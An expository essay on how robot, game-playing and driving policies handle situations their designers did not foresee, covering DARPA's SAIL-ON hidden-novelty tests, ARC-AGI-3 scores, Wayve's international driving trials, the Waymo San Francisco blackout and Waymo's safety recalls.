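A policy responds to an object's effects on its sensors and movements, so it does not need to have encountered the object in training. A glove changes the grip and shape of the robot hand's fingers, and training had varied friction and geometry. A poke from a toy giraffe pushes the cube, and Akkaya and colleagues had used networks with random weights to disturb the simulated hand, as a stand-in for physical effects they had not modelled. Training therefore covered much of what the giraffe could do, although the designers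 had not anticipated a giraffe.

Mud may have been familiar to ANYmal in the same indirect way. The simulated ground was rigid but uneven, so the robot had often put a foot down and found the ground lower than expected. Mud also makes feet slip, as low-friction ground does. If uneven ground and low friction together produce sensor readings similar to those in mud, and the same steps work in both, the policy can walk through mud without having learned anything about soft ground.

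Both conditions matter. Suppose a robot has learned to pull harder when tall grass drags on its leg. A loose cable may feel like grass at first, so the robot pulls harder, but the cable tightens and trips it. The robot responded wrongly to familiar sensor readings, as in Lehman and colleagues' example of the unknown mushroom.

Engineers could check for indirect coverage by recording the robot's sensor readings during a surprise and searching for simulator settings that reproduce them. If they find such settings within the training ranges, training had already covered the surprise, even though the engineers had not anticipated it. If they find none and the robot copes anyway, the policy has generalised beyond those ranges. The policy for OpenAI's simulated hand may have done this when researchers froze a random joint partway through a trial. It failed more often at first and then partly recovered.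 But a frozen joint may resemble a very stiff one, or one that a random network keeps disturbing, so training may have partly covered this too.

A robot trained on many surfaces can still trip on a new one. Fauna Robotics' robot could walk on almost every surface until it tripped on what the company's chief technology officer called an "extremely high-friction, textured carpet". The company then bought a lot of carpets. Fetch Robotics had trouble with its warehouse robots because its simulated workers always went to the nearest robot, and real workers did not. At Agility Robotics, some older robots occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had gradually flexed out of position. More varied training might have helped with the carpet and the workers, but a walking policy cannot correct a fault that switches off the robot.

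## Tests in which the change is hidden from the designers

Fauna Robotics' robot tripped on a carpet that was new to it and that its builders had not expected. In most laboratory tests, the situation is new only to the agent. When an agent is tested on Procgen levels it has never played, its designers still know what the level generator can vary and can choose a network and a training method to suit. If the score disappoints them, they can change the agent and try again on new levels from the same generator. After twenty rounds, the designers have fitted the agent to that kind of level, even though the levels themselves are still new to it.

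A test comes closer to an unforeseen situation if someone other than the designers chooses the change and keeps it secret from them. The designers then have to build an agent that copes with change in general. In the altered Atari games, by contrast, the same researchers chose both the agents and the changes.

### DARPA's secret novelties

From 2019 to 2023, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran such tests in a programme called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). In announcing it, DARPA (2019) contrasted chess and Go, which programs had mastered, with the surprises troops face, such as an enemy's unexpected move or unfamiliar terrain.

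DARPA selected ten teams to design agents and six to evaluate them. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), some of whom took part, explain in *Introduction to open-world AI* that in earlier work the same people had often designed and evaluated an agent, so the novelties in their tests were not truly unanticipated. DARPA therefore had the evaluation teams write programs that generated changes, and hide both the programs and the changes from the design teams. Each agent also had to work in several domains, so that its designers could not tailor it to one. The domains included Monopoly, Minecraft, a clone of Angry Birds, the shooting game ViZDoom and image recognition. Musliner, Pelican and colleagues, who built an agent called OpenMIND, credit teams from the University of Texas at Dallas, the Australian National University, Washington State University and the US Naval Research Laboratory with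 making the evaluations possible.

By the end of the programme the teams sorted novelties into eight types, which Holder and colleagues illustrate with chess.

| Type | Example in chess |
|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns |
| Agents | The opponent plays a new opening |
| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops start in each other's places |
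| Interactions | A piece that captures another also leaves the board |
| Environment | Every three turns, all pieces move forward one square |
| Goals | A player wins by capturing one piece of each type |
| Events | Captured pieces return after a delay |

The list does not rank changes by difficulty. A slower opponent may not affect an agent's play at all, while a new way of winning can turn its best moves into its worst. Holder and colleagues say that nobody has a clear way to measure in advance how hard a task is, partly because difficulty depends on the agent.

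In the final phase, each agent had to handle all eight types of change in three domains and in a separate military one. It also had to report which type it had met, in terms that both groups had agreed on. The designers therefore knew what kinds of change to expect, but not the specific changes. For example, a designer who knows that goals may change can build an agent that keeps checking what earns points.

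### Scoring detection and recovery

In each trial, an agent played a series of games or other tasks, having trained only on the normal version. The evaluators introduced a change at a point unknown to the agent. A baseline agent, a state-of-the-art program not designed to handle novelty, faced the same series.

An agent detected the change correctly if it raised the alarm after the change and not before. The evaluators recorded how often this happened, how many games it took, and how often the agent gave a false alarm. They judged recovery with two ratios:

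reaction = agent's performance after the change ÷ baseline's performance before the change

improvement = agent's performance after the change ÷ (agent's + baseline's performance after the change)

Suppose the baseline wins 80% of its games before the change and 30% after it, while the agent wins 60% after it. The agent's reaction score is 0.75 and its improvement score is 0.67. An improvement score of 0.5 would mean that the agent did only as well as the baseline. The improvement score can be high even when the agent plays badly. If the baseline wins only 1% of its games after the change and the agent wins 3%, the improvement score rises to 0.75, although the agent loses nearly every game and its reaction score is only 0.04.

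The evaluators also calculated both ratios over just the first tenth of the games after the change. Those early scores come closest to measuring zero-shot transfer, because the overall scores also reflect what an agent learns in later games.

Holder and colleagues report lessons from the programme's three major evaluations, but not the agents' scores. One lesson was that recovery did not depend directly on accurate detection. Some agents kept performing well because their method did not rely on whatever had changed. For example, a chess program that works out every move by search can play well with the rooks and bishops swapped without detecting the change. Identifying the type of novelty did not help agents much either.

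Holder and colleagues summarise a study in which one of the evaluation teams changed the physics of the Angry Birds clone and tested both people and agents. The agents had become better at detecting and adapting to such changes, but people still outperformed them. Outsiders have trouble checking such results because reviewers can't see the tests, which are kept secret so that they stay useful.

### Predict, compare, repair

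Several SAIL-ON agents respond to novelty in a similar way, using a model of their world to predict what an action will do and comparing the prediction with what happens. If the two differ too much, the agent looks for a change to the model that would explain the difference, then plans again with the repaired model. HYDRA, one of the agents that Holder and colleagues describe, works this way in the Angry Birds clone, a version of Minecraft and a pole-balancing task. Coltrane, which its designers tested on Monopoly and ViZDoom, searches for the smallest changes to its model that fit the observations.

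The following example has invented numbers and ignores air resistance. An agent launches a bird from a slingshot at speed v and angle θ, and its model predicts that the bird will land at a distance of

v² sin(2θ) ÷ g

where g is the strength of gravity. At 14 metres a second and 45°, with normal gravity of 9.8 m/s², the prediction is 20 metres. The bird lands at 16. Earlier predictions were never wrong by more than half a metre, so the agent registers a mismatch, and it repeats the shot in case the first was a fluke. The second bird also lands at 16 metres.

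The agent now looks for a change to its model that would explain the shortfall. Gravity could be 12.25 m/s², or the slingshot could be weaker and launch birds at 12.5 m/s. The flight would last 1.6 seconds with stronger gravity and 1.8 seconds with a weaker slingshot. The agent measures 1.6 seconds, so it changes the value of gravity in its model.

Next the agent has to hit a pig 15 metres away. The old model gives an angle of 24°, which would now drop the bird 3 metres short. The repaired model gives 35°. A pig 18 metres away is out of reach at any angle, so the agent needs a new plan, such as knocking a nearer tower onto the pig.

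The agent could aim without knowing which repair was correct, because a bird's path depends only on the ratio of gravity to the square of its launch speed, and both repairs give the same ratio. This may partly explain why characterising novelties helped so little in SAIL-ON. The difference does matter for the tower, because stronger gravity makes blocks fall faster and a weaker slingshot doesn't.

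The cycle also depends on what the agent can repair. This agent could find a new value for gravity because its model already contained gravity. If a wind had been added and the model had no term for wind, the agent might have settled on a false value for gravity that fitted the first few shots but failed when the wind changed direction. An agent that can write new rules into its model can make more kinds of repair, but its designers still supply the language for those rules. Each pass through the cycle also uses up attempts, which matters little in Angry Birds.

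### Stopping, asking and acting cautiously

An agent that has noticed a mismatch must do something while it looks for the explanation. Stopping is often the simplest choice, but it can be dangerous. A floor-cleaning robot can usually stop in a corridor with little risk, but in a fire it could block the exit, and a drone that stops its motors will fall.

An agent can ask a person for knowledge it lacks, as robotaxis already do when they request confirmation from remote staff. But the person has to reply in time and be able to see what matters. Asking works worst when many machines meet the same novelty at once. If one operator supervises 40 machines, and each sends one request an hour that takes a minute to answer, the operator is busy for 40 minutes of every hour. If an unforeseen event makes every machine send a request every ten minutes, the requests add up to 240 minutes of work an hour.

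Acting cautiously usually means slowing down, keeping a greater distance and preferring actions that the agent can reverse. The agent can do this without a safe place to stop or an available operator. But it decides which actions are cautious using the same model that has just failed. Slowing down is sensible on most unfamiliar ground, for example, but a wheeled vehicle that slows down on soft sand may get stuck.

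If p is the probability that the agent's intended action is unacceptable, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of asking, the agent should ask whenever

pL > c

If a failure loses 100 points and asking for help loses 1 point, the agent should ask when the probability of failure is above 1%. Detecting a novelty is not enough to estimate this probability, because a harmless novelty can produce as large a mismatch as a dangerous one.

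### Learning where a simulator is blind

One way to estimate p is to have a person watch the agent in the real world and flag its mistakes. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) considers a driving simulator without emergency vehicles. A car trained in it has no feature for recognising an ambulance, so its input is the same whether or not there is an ambulance on the road. The car will confidently keep driving when it should pull over. Checking for unfamiliar inputs would not help, because the input looks familiar.

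A blind spot is a simulator state in which the agent's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that look like that state. A single objection to the action therefore proves that the state is a blind spot, but no number of approvals can rule one out. If one in 50 of the real situations behind a state includes an ambulance, there is still a 55% chance that the first 30 checked include none.

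A classifier learns from such feedback to estimate the probability that each state is a blind spot, including states nobody has checked. This works only if blind spots correlate with something the agent can perceive. For instance, an ambulance may be larger than most vehicles, so a car that perceives size can learn to treat large vehicles with caution.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on two simple games. In their version of Flappy Bird, the agent learned to fly high and swoop down to pass between pipes. They then moved it to a world where some pipes were copper and the agent lost 100 points for flying high near them. The agent could not see what a pipe was made of. A program that had mastered the second world supervised the agent in place of a human. It either corrected the agent during play or gave demonstrations, and in one version it also reviewed the places where the agent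 would have acted differently. Afterwards, the agent asked for help whenever its classifier flagged a blind spot. The table shows results with a lenient supervisor, which objected only to the more serious mistakes.

| Agent | How often it asked | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0% | −316 |
| Learned from demonstrations with review | 5% | −373 |
| Learned from demonstrations alone | 23% | −186 |
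| Learned from corrections | 14% | −125 |
| Always asks | 100% | 13 |

With corrections, the agent closed 58% of the gap between never asking for help and always asking, while asking 14% of the time. With demonstrations and review, it did worse than with no help. The expert flew low from the start, so its demonstrations never covered the dangerous states higher up. The agent's opening moves differed from the expert's but passed review because they were not yet harmful. The agent therefore did not ask for help and flew high into states it had learned nothing about.

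These results are probably optimistic, because a program that always knows the best move is a more reliable supervisor than a tired person. The method also needs feedback from the world where the agent will work. Somebody has to notice the mistake a car makes with its first ambulance before the method can prepare the car for a second one, or for a fire engine that resembles an ambulance.

### Unknown games for current models

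General-purpose AI models now face hidden tests too. The best known is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026 with 135 turn-based games. The games come without instructions, so a model has to find out what its actions do, work out the goal and then reach it. Some of the games are public, but the foundation keeps others hidden, and ARC Prize (2026) says this prevents anyone from memorising them.

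The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. For each level, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the original formula was

score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

with a maximum of 1. A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 scores 1%, so trying everything at random earns almost nothing. The human figure came at first from the second-best of ten people who were playing the game for the first time. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* concluded that this rewarded luck, and the foundation switched to more typical play. It now uses the median number of actions among the players who completed the level, from tests with about 500 members of the public.

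The new baseline is more lenient. If the second-best player took 20 actions and the median player 30, a model that took 40 would score 56% instead of 25%. This makes early and late scores hard to compare exactly, but it cannot explain the progress since March. Doubling the human action count would raise the best launch score from 0.37% to no more than 1.5%.

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.2% in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported far higher scores in September. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives the results the foundation released on 4 December.

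| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard set-up | With the provider's memory tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.37% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The providers' tools also preserve its reasoning from one request to the next. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes an earlier model that spent a long time on each action and made little progress because the test software discarded its private reasoning after every move. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, considers such tools fair if they are available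 to every customer and were not made for the test. The gap between the columns is further evidence that an agent in an unfamiliar world needs memory, as theorists had found for much simpler agents.

GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels when it used its provider's tools and its highest reasoning setting. In another set-up it could also write and run code, and its work on a maze with guards resembled the SAIL-ON cycle, except that it was not given a model of the maze to repair. It first wrote a program for finding its way, then added rules for combat, modelled the moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what it observed.

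These results weaken the general claim that trained systems cannot handle situations their designers never listed. They are weaker evidence about whether a policy can act well immediately. An ARC-AGI-3 player expects a new game and can experiment before it commits to a plan, whereas a SAIL-ON agent had to discover that a game it knew had changed. ARC Prize also points out that its games are deterministic, have fixed mechanics and goals, and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

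In 2024, Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski proposed "games of Knightian uncertainty", in which the rules change without warning and the agent has neither earlier data on the new rules nor a model of them. Some variants would be close to the original game and others far from it. In chess, a slightly wider board might count as a close variant, and letting players return captured pieces to the board as their own might count as a distant one. Testing both kinds would show whether an agent's performance declines gradually or collapses, though distance is as hard to define as difficulty.

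### What developers learn about a secret

Even when a change is kept completely secret from the designers, an evaluator has thought of it. Holder and colleagues concede that true open-world tasks are the ones nobody has considered yet, even in a simulation. The game must also still run and be possible to score after the change, which rules out many of the things that go wrong outside a laboratory.

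Hidden tests also become less surprising over time, because developers learn what kind of surprise to expect. The public examples of ARC-AGI-3 games reveal the format of the hidden games, though not the games themselves. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Opus 5 was developed after that format became public. Anthropic could have trained it on similar puzzles, with rewards for exploring and discovering rules, though there is no evidence that Anthropic used the hidden games. Opus 5 quadrupled the record on ARC-AGI-3 but only tied with Kimi K3 and Fable 5 on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles made by Guanghan Ning. The two tests may measure different skills, but one would expect this pattern if some of the ARC-AGI-3 gain came from familiarity with the format.

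Preparing for one game can be almost useless in another. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one ARC-AGI-3 game with software that people had written by hand for that game. With the same kind of help, it scored zero on a game it had not seen before. Organisers can respond by replacing the test. The ARC Prize Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027.

Evaluators can also use something new that nobody created as a test. OpenAI cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick, an American business professor, in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. The game was made to entertain people, so AI developers had no earlier tests from which to learn its makers' habits. But it is a sequel, and training on text about the original would prepare a model for much of it.

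## Driving systems in unfamiliar places and events

Public roads expose driving policies to situations that no evaluator chose. Wayve has tested its policy on three continents in countries where it had never driven, with a person ready to take over. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has run thousands of cars with nobody at the wheel in familiar American cities, long enough for unusual events to occur.

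### From Britain to America

Wayve's first American results support Lehman and colleagues' view that zero-shot transfer between Britain and America is difficult. The model improved fivefold with its first 100 hours of American data. EV Magazine attributes a 40-fold improvement to the next 400 hours, but does not explain what Wayve measured or whether the 40-fold figure includes the earlier gain.

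If the measure was the average distance between interventions by a safety driver, a 40-fold gain over all 500 hours would mean the model at first drove about a fortieth as far between interventions as it did at the end. If the 40-fold gain came on top of the fivefold one, the model at first drove about a two-hundredth as far. Either way, it needed American data, though not much, before it could drive in the United States nearly as well as at home.

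Wayve then tried the model in Germany without training it on any German data. James (2025), in *Wayve's latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving*, reports that early results there were three times as good as the first American ones. Germany was an easier step because the model had already learned to drive on the right. The early German results may still have been poor, because if both figures use the same measure, the model began there at less than a tenth of the level it eventually reached in America.

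Data from one country also helped in others. According to James, training on British, American and German data together improved the model in all three countries more than training on local data alone. EVMagz reports that in Japan, where people drive on the left, performance doubled within a month with only 1% of the data collected locally. All these figures come from Wayve, which sells the system to carmakers.

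### Ninety cities without retraining

Wayve's tour covered 90 cities in 90 days. Wayve had no earlier data from 14% of the cities (about 13) and only sparse data, supplied by carmakers and other partners, from another 47% (about 42). The model therefore had little or no local experience in more than half of the cities.

"No retraining" means that engineers did not adjust the model between cities. It had already learned from Wayve's own fleets in London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo, and from partners' recordings. Because Tokyo is less than an hour from Yokohama, Yokohama's backstreets were a much easier test for this model than they would have been for one trained only in Britain.

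Wayve trains one large network on recorded driving, much of it unlabelled and some of it low-quality video, instead of programming rules for each country or relying on detailed maps. Reuters describes the system as one that learns from humans. The move to the United States and the tour are therefore better evidence about learned driving policies in general than about policies learned by trial and error.

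It is also hard to judge how well the system drove on the tour, because safety drivers supervised all of its more than 10,000 hours and the company's report gives no intervention rate. Without that rate, readers cannot tell whether drivers took over every ten hours (about 1,000 times in total) or every thousand hours (about ten times). Comparing the intervention rate in the 13 cities without earlier data with the rate in London would measure the generalisation gap directly.

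Wayve intended to reach 500 cities by the end of 2025. The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, which invests in Wayve, repeats the company's claim that it passed that number without tuning the model to any city, using training data from more than 70 countries. As the data cover more countries, fewer places remain where anyone could repeat the original experiment.

### A person at the wheel in London

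London, Wayve's home city, got its first autonomous taxi service on 3 September 2026, when Uber began offering rides in Wayve's cars. CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* describes a fleet of 15 electric Fords that can go anywhere in the city except the airport. Each has a trained supervisor in the driving seat.

The immediate reason for the supervisor was the licence. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that Transport for London licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, the category that covers minicabs. The law requires such a car to have a licensed driver who stays ready to intervene and is responsible for the journey. A separate permit scheme has allowed trials without a driver since 15 May 2026, but no operator in London had completed even the first stage of an application when the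 service began.

Popa says a person had to be in the car for legal rather than technical reasons, but that doesn't show how the cars would do alone. Some passengers noticed mistakes, according to UA.News' *Uber launches Britain’s first autonomous taxi service in London*, which summarises a report by the magazine Autocar. In Whitehall, a Wayve car stopped behind a car parked in the middle of the road, apparently treating it as the end of a queue, and the safety driver had to steer round it. Without a safety driver, the Wayve car might have waited there until the parked car's owner came back.

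Whitehall is familiar territory for Wayve, which has collected data in London for years, but the city is still difficult to drive in. Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, told CBS News that London has more than ten times as many cyclists and pedestrians as cities like San Francisco, and more than ten times as much roadwork. The company itself told Reuters that end-to-end models, in which one network turns sensor readings into driving, "aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale".

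In late October, fully autonomous vehicles were still not available on British roads, according to Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026). The ride-hailing company Freenow hopes to offer driverless rides in London in 2027. Eastern Eye's *Sadiq Khan warns of congestion and job losses* reports that Freenow is testing about 24 cars made by the Chinese company Baidu in the borough of Brent.

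### People who drive abroad

People start driving in a new country with far less preparation. Britain lets most visitors with a full foreign licence drive a car for up to 12 months without taking a British test, and most tourists have to cope with the unfamiliar roads immediately. A person who drives for an hour a day would take about 16 months to match the 500 hours of American data that Wayve's model needed.

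Human drivers make mistakes when they switch to the other side of the road. British police have for years been able to record "inexperience of driving on the left" as a factor in a crash. These reports alone are not enough to calculate a crash rate, because they do not include how many miles visitors drove without trouble. Visitors may also crash because they are tired, lost or in an unfamiliar hire car.

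A fair study would compare visitors who share those handicaps but are used to driving on different sides. In Britain, for example, researchers could compare crashes per mile among French visitors, who drive on the right at home, and Irish visitors, who drive on the left. The difference would roughly measure what people lose by switching sides. For Wayve, the equivalent would be to compare its first intervention rate in America with its rate in Britain. The human and Wayve results would still not be quite comparable, because an intervention by a cautious safety driver is much less serious than a crash.

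A human visitor also has advantages that the 500-hour figure doesn't reflect, such as being able to read the rules on the plane, ask the car hire clerk about turning right on red, and follow the car in front when unsure. Wayve's model got most of its knowledge of American driving from recordings of people who had already done these things.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

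The cars were designed to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, where each driver stops and then takes a turn, as Californian law requires of people. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car could also send staff a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Staff look at what the car has encountered and send back advice, but they do not drive it remotely.

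Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time so many cars requested checks at once that a backlog formed. Some waited in the road for a response and added to the congestion, which would have made the next junctions harder for the cars behind them.

A backlog of this kind can grow quickly after a modest rise in demand. Suppose staff can answer eight requests a minute. If the cars send seven a minute, almost every car gets a prompt answer. If they send 12, the queue grows by four a minute. After half an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait 15 minutes. If that car is stopped in front of cars that have already received their answers, it may hold them up too.

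Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed this last problem in the photographs, where some robotaxis were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he suggests that staff might have had to free particular cars first to clear a jam, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

Mobile networks also failed during the blackout, so some requests or answers may not have got through. In a statement reposted by LightSource, a Waymo spokesperson acknowledged that the outage had delayed some confirmations by affecting local connectivity. Waymo's later account mentions only the spike in requests. Nobody outside Waymo can tell how much of the delay came from each cause.

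The city and the company have since published several measures of the disruption:

| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Waymo cars in the blackout area, noon to 11 p.m. | 829 |
| Dark signals crossed that day | more than 7,000 |
| Stoppages of two minutes or more | nearly 1,600 |
| Cars that people had to retrieve | at least 63 |
| Longest reported delay to an ambulance | 40 minutes |

The first figure comes from Waymo's filing with a California regulator. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports the number of stoppages, which city officials took from Waymo's data. The stoppages average about two per car. The SFCTA, the county's transport authority, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is almost certainly a count of stoppages, since Waymo had fewer cars than that in the whole city. The authority also says Waymo's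 cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the blackout.

If all the long stoppages happened at dark signals, the cars had about one for every four or five dark signals they crossed. A designer who tested one car at one dark junction would probably have passed it, because the car would have stopped, perhaps sent staff a request, received an answer within seconds and moved on. The same behaviour caused trouble when hundreds of cars relied on one pool of staff, even though no car misinterpreted a dark traffic light.

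Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous-vehicle safety, therefore told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. But the cars' policy also contributed, because it determined when a car asked for help and whether it waited in a live traffic lane for the answer. As part of its remedy, Waymo changed the cars' software to give them information about regional power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively.

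In its filing, Waymo calls the blackout a novel challenge. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, told Axios that it was "not an edge case" because California loses power all the time. The disagreement is easier to settle if the dark signal and the volume of requests about it are considered separately. Waymo had anticipated the dark signal, written a rule for it and used that rule in earlier outages, but had not prepared for the number of requests from a much larger fleet in a much larger outage.

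Smith and Matthew Wansley, another law professor, had already called for emergency planning that allowed for lost communications and overwhelmed remote staff. A paper co-written by Wansley urged regulators to check such plans before an emergency. Smart Cities Dive dates it to 14 October 2025, about two months before the blackout. The possibility was therefore unforeseen only in the weaker sense that Waymo's preparations did not include it. In Steele and Stefánsson's terms, the company's limited awareness was closer to absent-mindedness than to lacking the concept.

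Lehman and colleagues warned that copies of one policy can fail together. This was that kind of event, but it also depended on a shared resource. Using five different driving policies would not have helped if they had all relied on the same staff for answers.

### What Waymo's recalls were about

American carmakers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and say how they will fix them. A Waymo recall is usually a software update, so the cars need not return to a workshop. Waymo writes its defect reports itself, but they describe the failures in more detail than its publicity does.

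Waymo filed six recalls between May 2025 and November 2026. In the table, "foreseen" means that the software already had some way of handling the situation, or that the situation is so ordinary in driving that any designer would have considered it. "Rare" means that a car would meet the situation on few trips. "New" would mean that the designers had not thought of that kind of situation.

| Recall | What the cars did | Class |
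|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hit obstacles in the road | Foreseen |
| December 2025 | Passed stopped school buses | Foreseen |
| May 2026 | Drove into flooded lanes on faster roads | Foreseen but rare |
| July 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | Foreseen |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Foreseen |
| November 2026 | Did not stay stopped for police directing traffic | Foreseen but rare |

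None of these Waymo recalls belongs in the "new" class. The earliest covered 1,212 vehicles with software from before November 2024 (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025) and followed minor crashes (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, 2026). The two latest affected the whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

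The school-bus failure shows that designers can still miss problems in a familiar situation. American drivers must stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's software had features to prevent a car from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), these features made cars pass stopped school buses only after Waymo released software in August 2025 with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. A car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes wrongly classified itself as blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way.

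Research on transfer usually examines how a fixed policy copes with a new situation. Here, Waymo changed the policy while school buses and the law stayed the same, and the new policy failed in a way its predecessor had not. Police issued 12 citations for the behaviour between late September and mid-November, and no car hit anyone.

The flood recall followed an incident in San Antonio, Texas, on 20 April 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed but kept going. WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026) reports that floodwater swept the car into a creek and that crews recovered it four days later. Another empty Waymo had needed rescuing from high water in the same city on 4 April.

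An agent that detects a hazard must still decide what to do about it, as Lehman and colleagues argued with their mushroom example. This car had a category for the hazard and rightly slowed down, but that was not enough. Waymo's first remedy was to keep its cars away from places and weather in which they were likely to meet a flooded high-speed road. This protects passengers by limiting where and when the company uses the policy, but it does not make the policy any better at handling floods.

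NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which Waymo cars on freeways drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software may not have recognised the construction zone, or may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards.

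In the school-bus case, a sensible rule, keeping out of the bus's way, overrode another. The same may have happened on the freeways with the rule of avoiding hazards. Testing each rule separately will not show which takes priority when they conflict. A driving system with 100 such rules would have 4,950 pairs to check, before any combinations of three. A learned policy need not contain explicit rules, but it still makes the same trade-offs, and its designers may find it harder to see how.

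Waymo's school-bus fix also tests the usual cycle of fixing each failure and trying again. Waymo finished installing it on 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the recorded violations had happened after it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* also reports Waymo's reply that it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026. The cycle may therefore have worked eventually, but one round was not enough, even for a familiar situation.

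The construction fix had a similar history. All affected cars had new software by the end of June 2026. In November, California barred Waymo from its freeways over repeated incidents in construction zones, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company was still working on a fix for closed lanes. It had already updated how the cars respond to manual traffic control, after a collision in which a car followed a police officer's directions but something then briefly hid the officer from view.

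These failures occurred in a fleet that, according to Waymo, is much safer than human drivers on average. The Los Angeles Times cites company data from 170 million driverless miles, in which Waymo's cars were 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. Most of those miles were ordinary driving, so the average can be good even if the cars perform poorly in floods or beside traffic cones.

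The table also doesn't prove that truly new situations are harmless or uncommon. To file a recall, a company must be able to describe a defect and offer a remedy, which is easiest when similar failures keep happening. A single strange event may not lead to a recall. None of the six recalls concerns the San Francisco blackout, though it stopped far more cars than the seven that entered construction lanes in the Bay Area.

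One incident behind California's ban comes closer to a situation nobody anticipated. Highway police sometimes slow traffic by weaving a patrol car across all the lanes with its lights on, so that workers ahead can clear the road. A Waymo car caught behind one of these rolling roadblocks tried to drive past it, and the police had to hold it back. Hogan recalls in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that he had never heard of the manoeuvre when he first met it on a freeway after moving to California. He was confused, but he guessed that he was not supposed to overtake the swerving police car, so he slowed down and stayed behind it. The police use the manoeuvre routinely, so Waymo could have prepared its cars for it. Hogan responded correctly without preparation, but this is only one driver's recollection, and other newcomers to California may well have tried to overtake.

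## How much of the unknown simulation and testing can cover

Waymo's fleet had driven many millions of miles before one of its cars tried to pass a rolling roadblock. Each mile can reveal another situation that the cars handle badly, and enough miles without a failure are evidence that few such situations remain. Statisticians can calculate how strong that evidence is without listing what might go wrong, but only if future driving resembles the driving already recorded.

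### Miles without a failure

Suppose a car has the same probability p of failing at every dark traffic signal, and that each crossing is independent of the others. The chance that it crosses n dark signals without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

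p ≈ 3/n

After 100 crossings without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that the car fails at no more than 3% of dark signals. The engineer doesn't have to list the possible causes of failure, because any failure in a trial counts, whatever its cause.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock treated each mile as a trial. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far. If one person died, the company would need about 435 million miles. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, estimating their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the company would have to observe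 96 deaths. They concluded that no developer could demonstrate safety before release by test driving alone.

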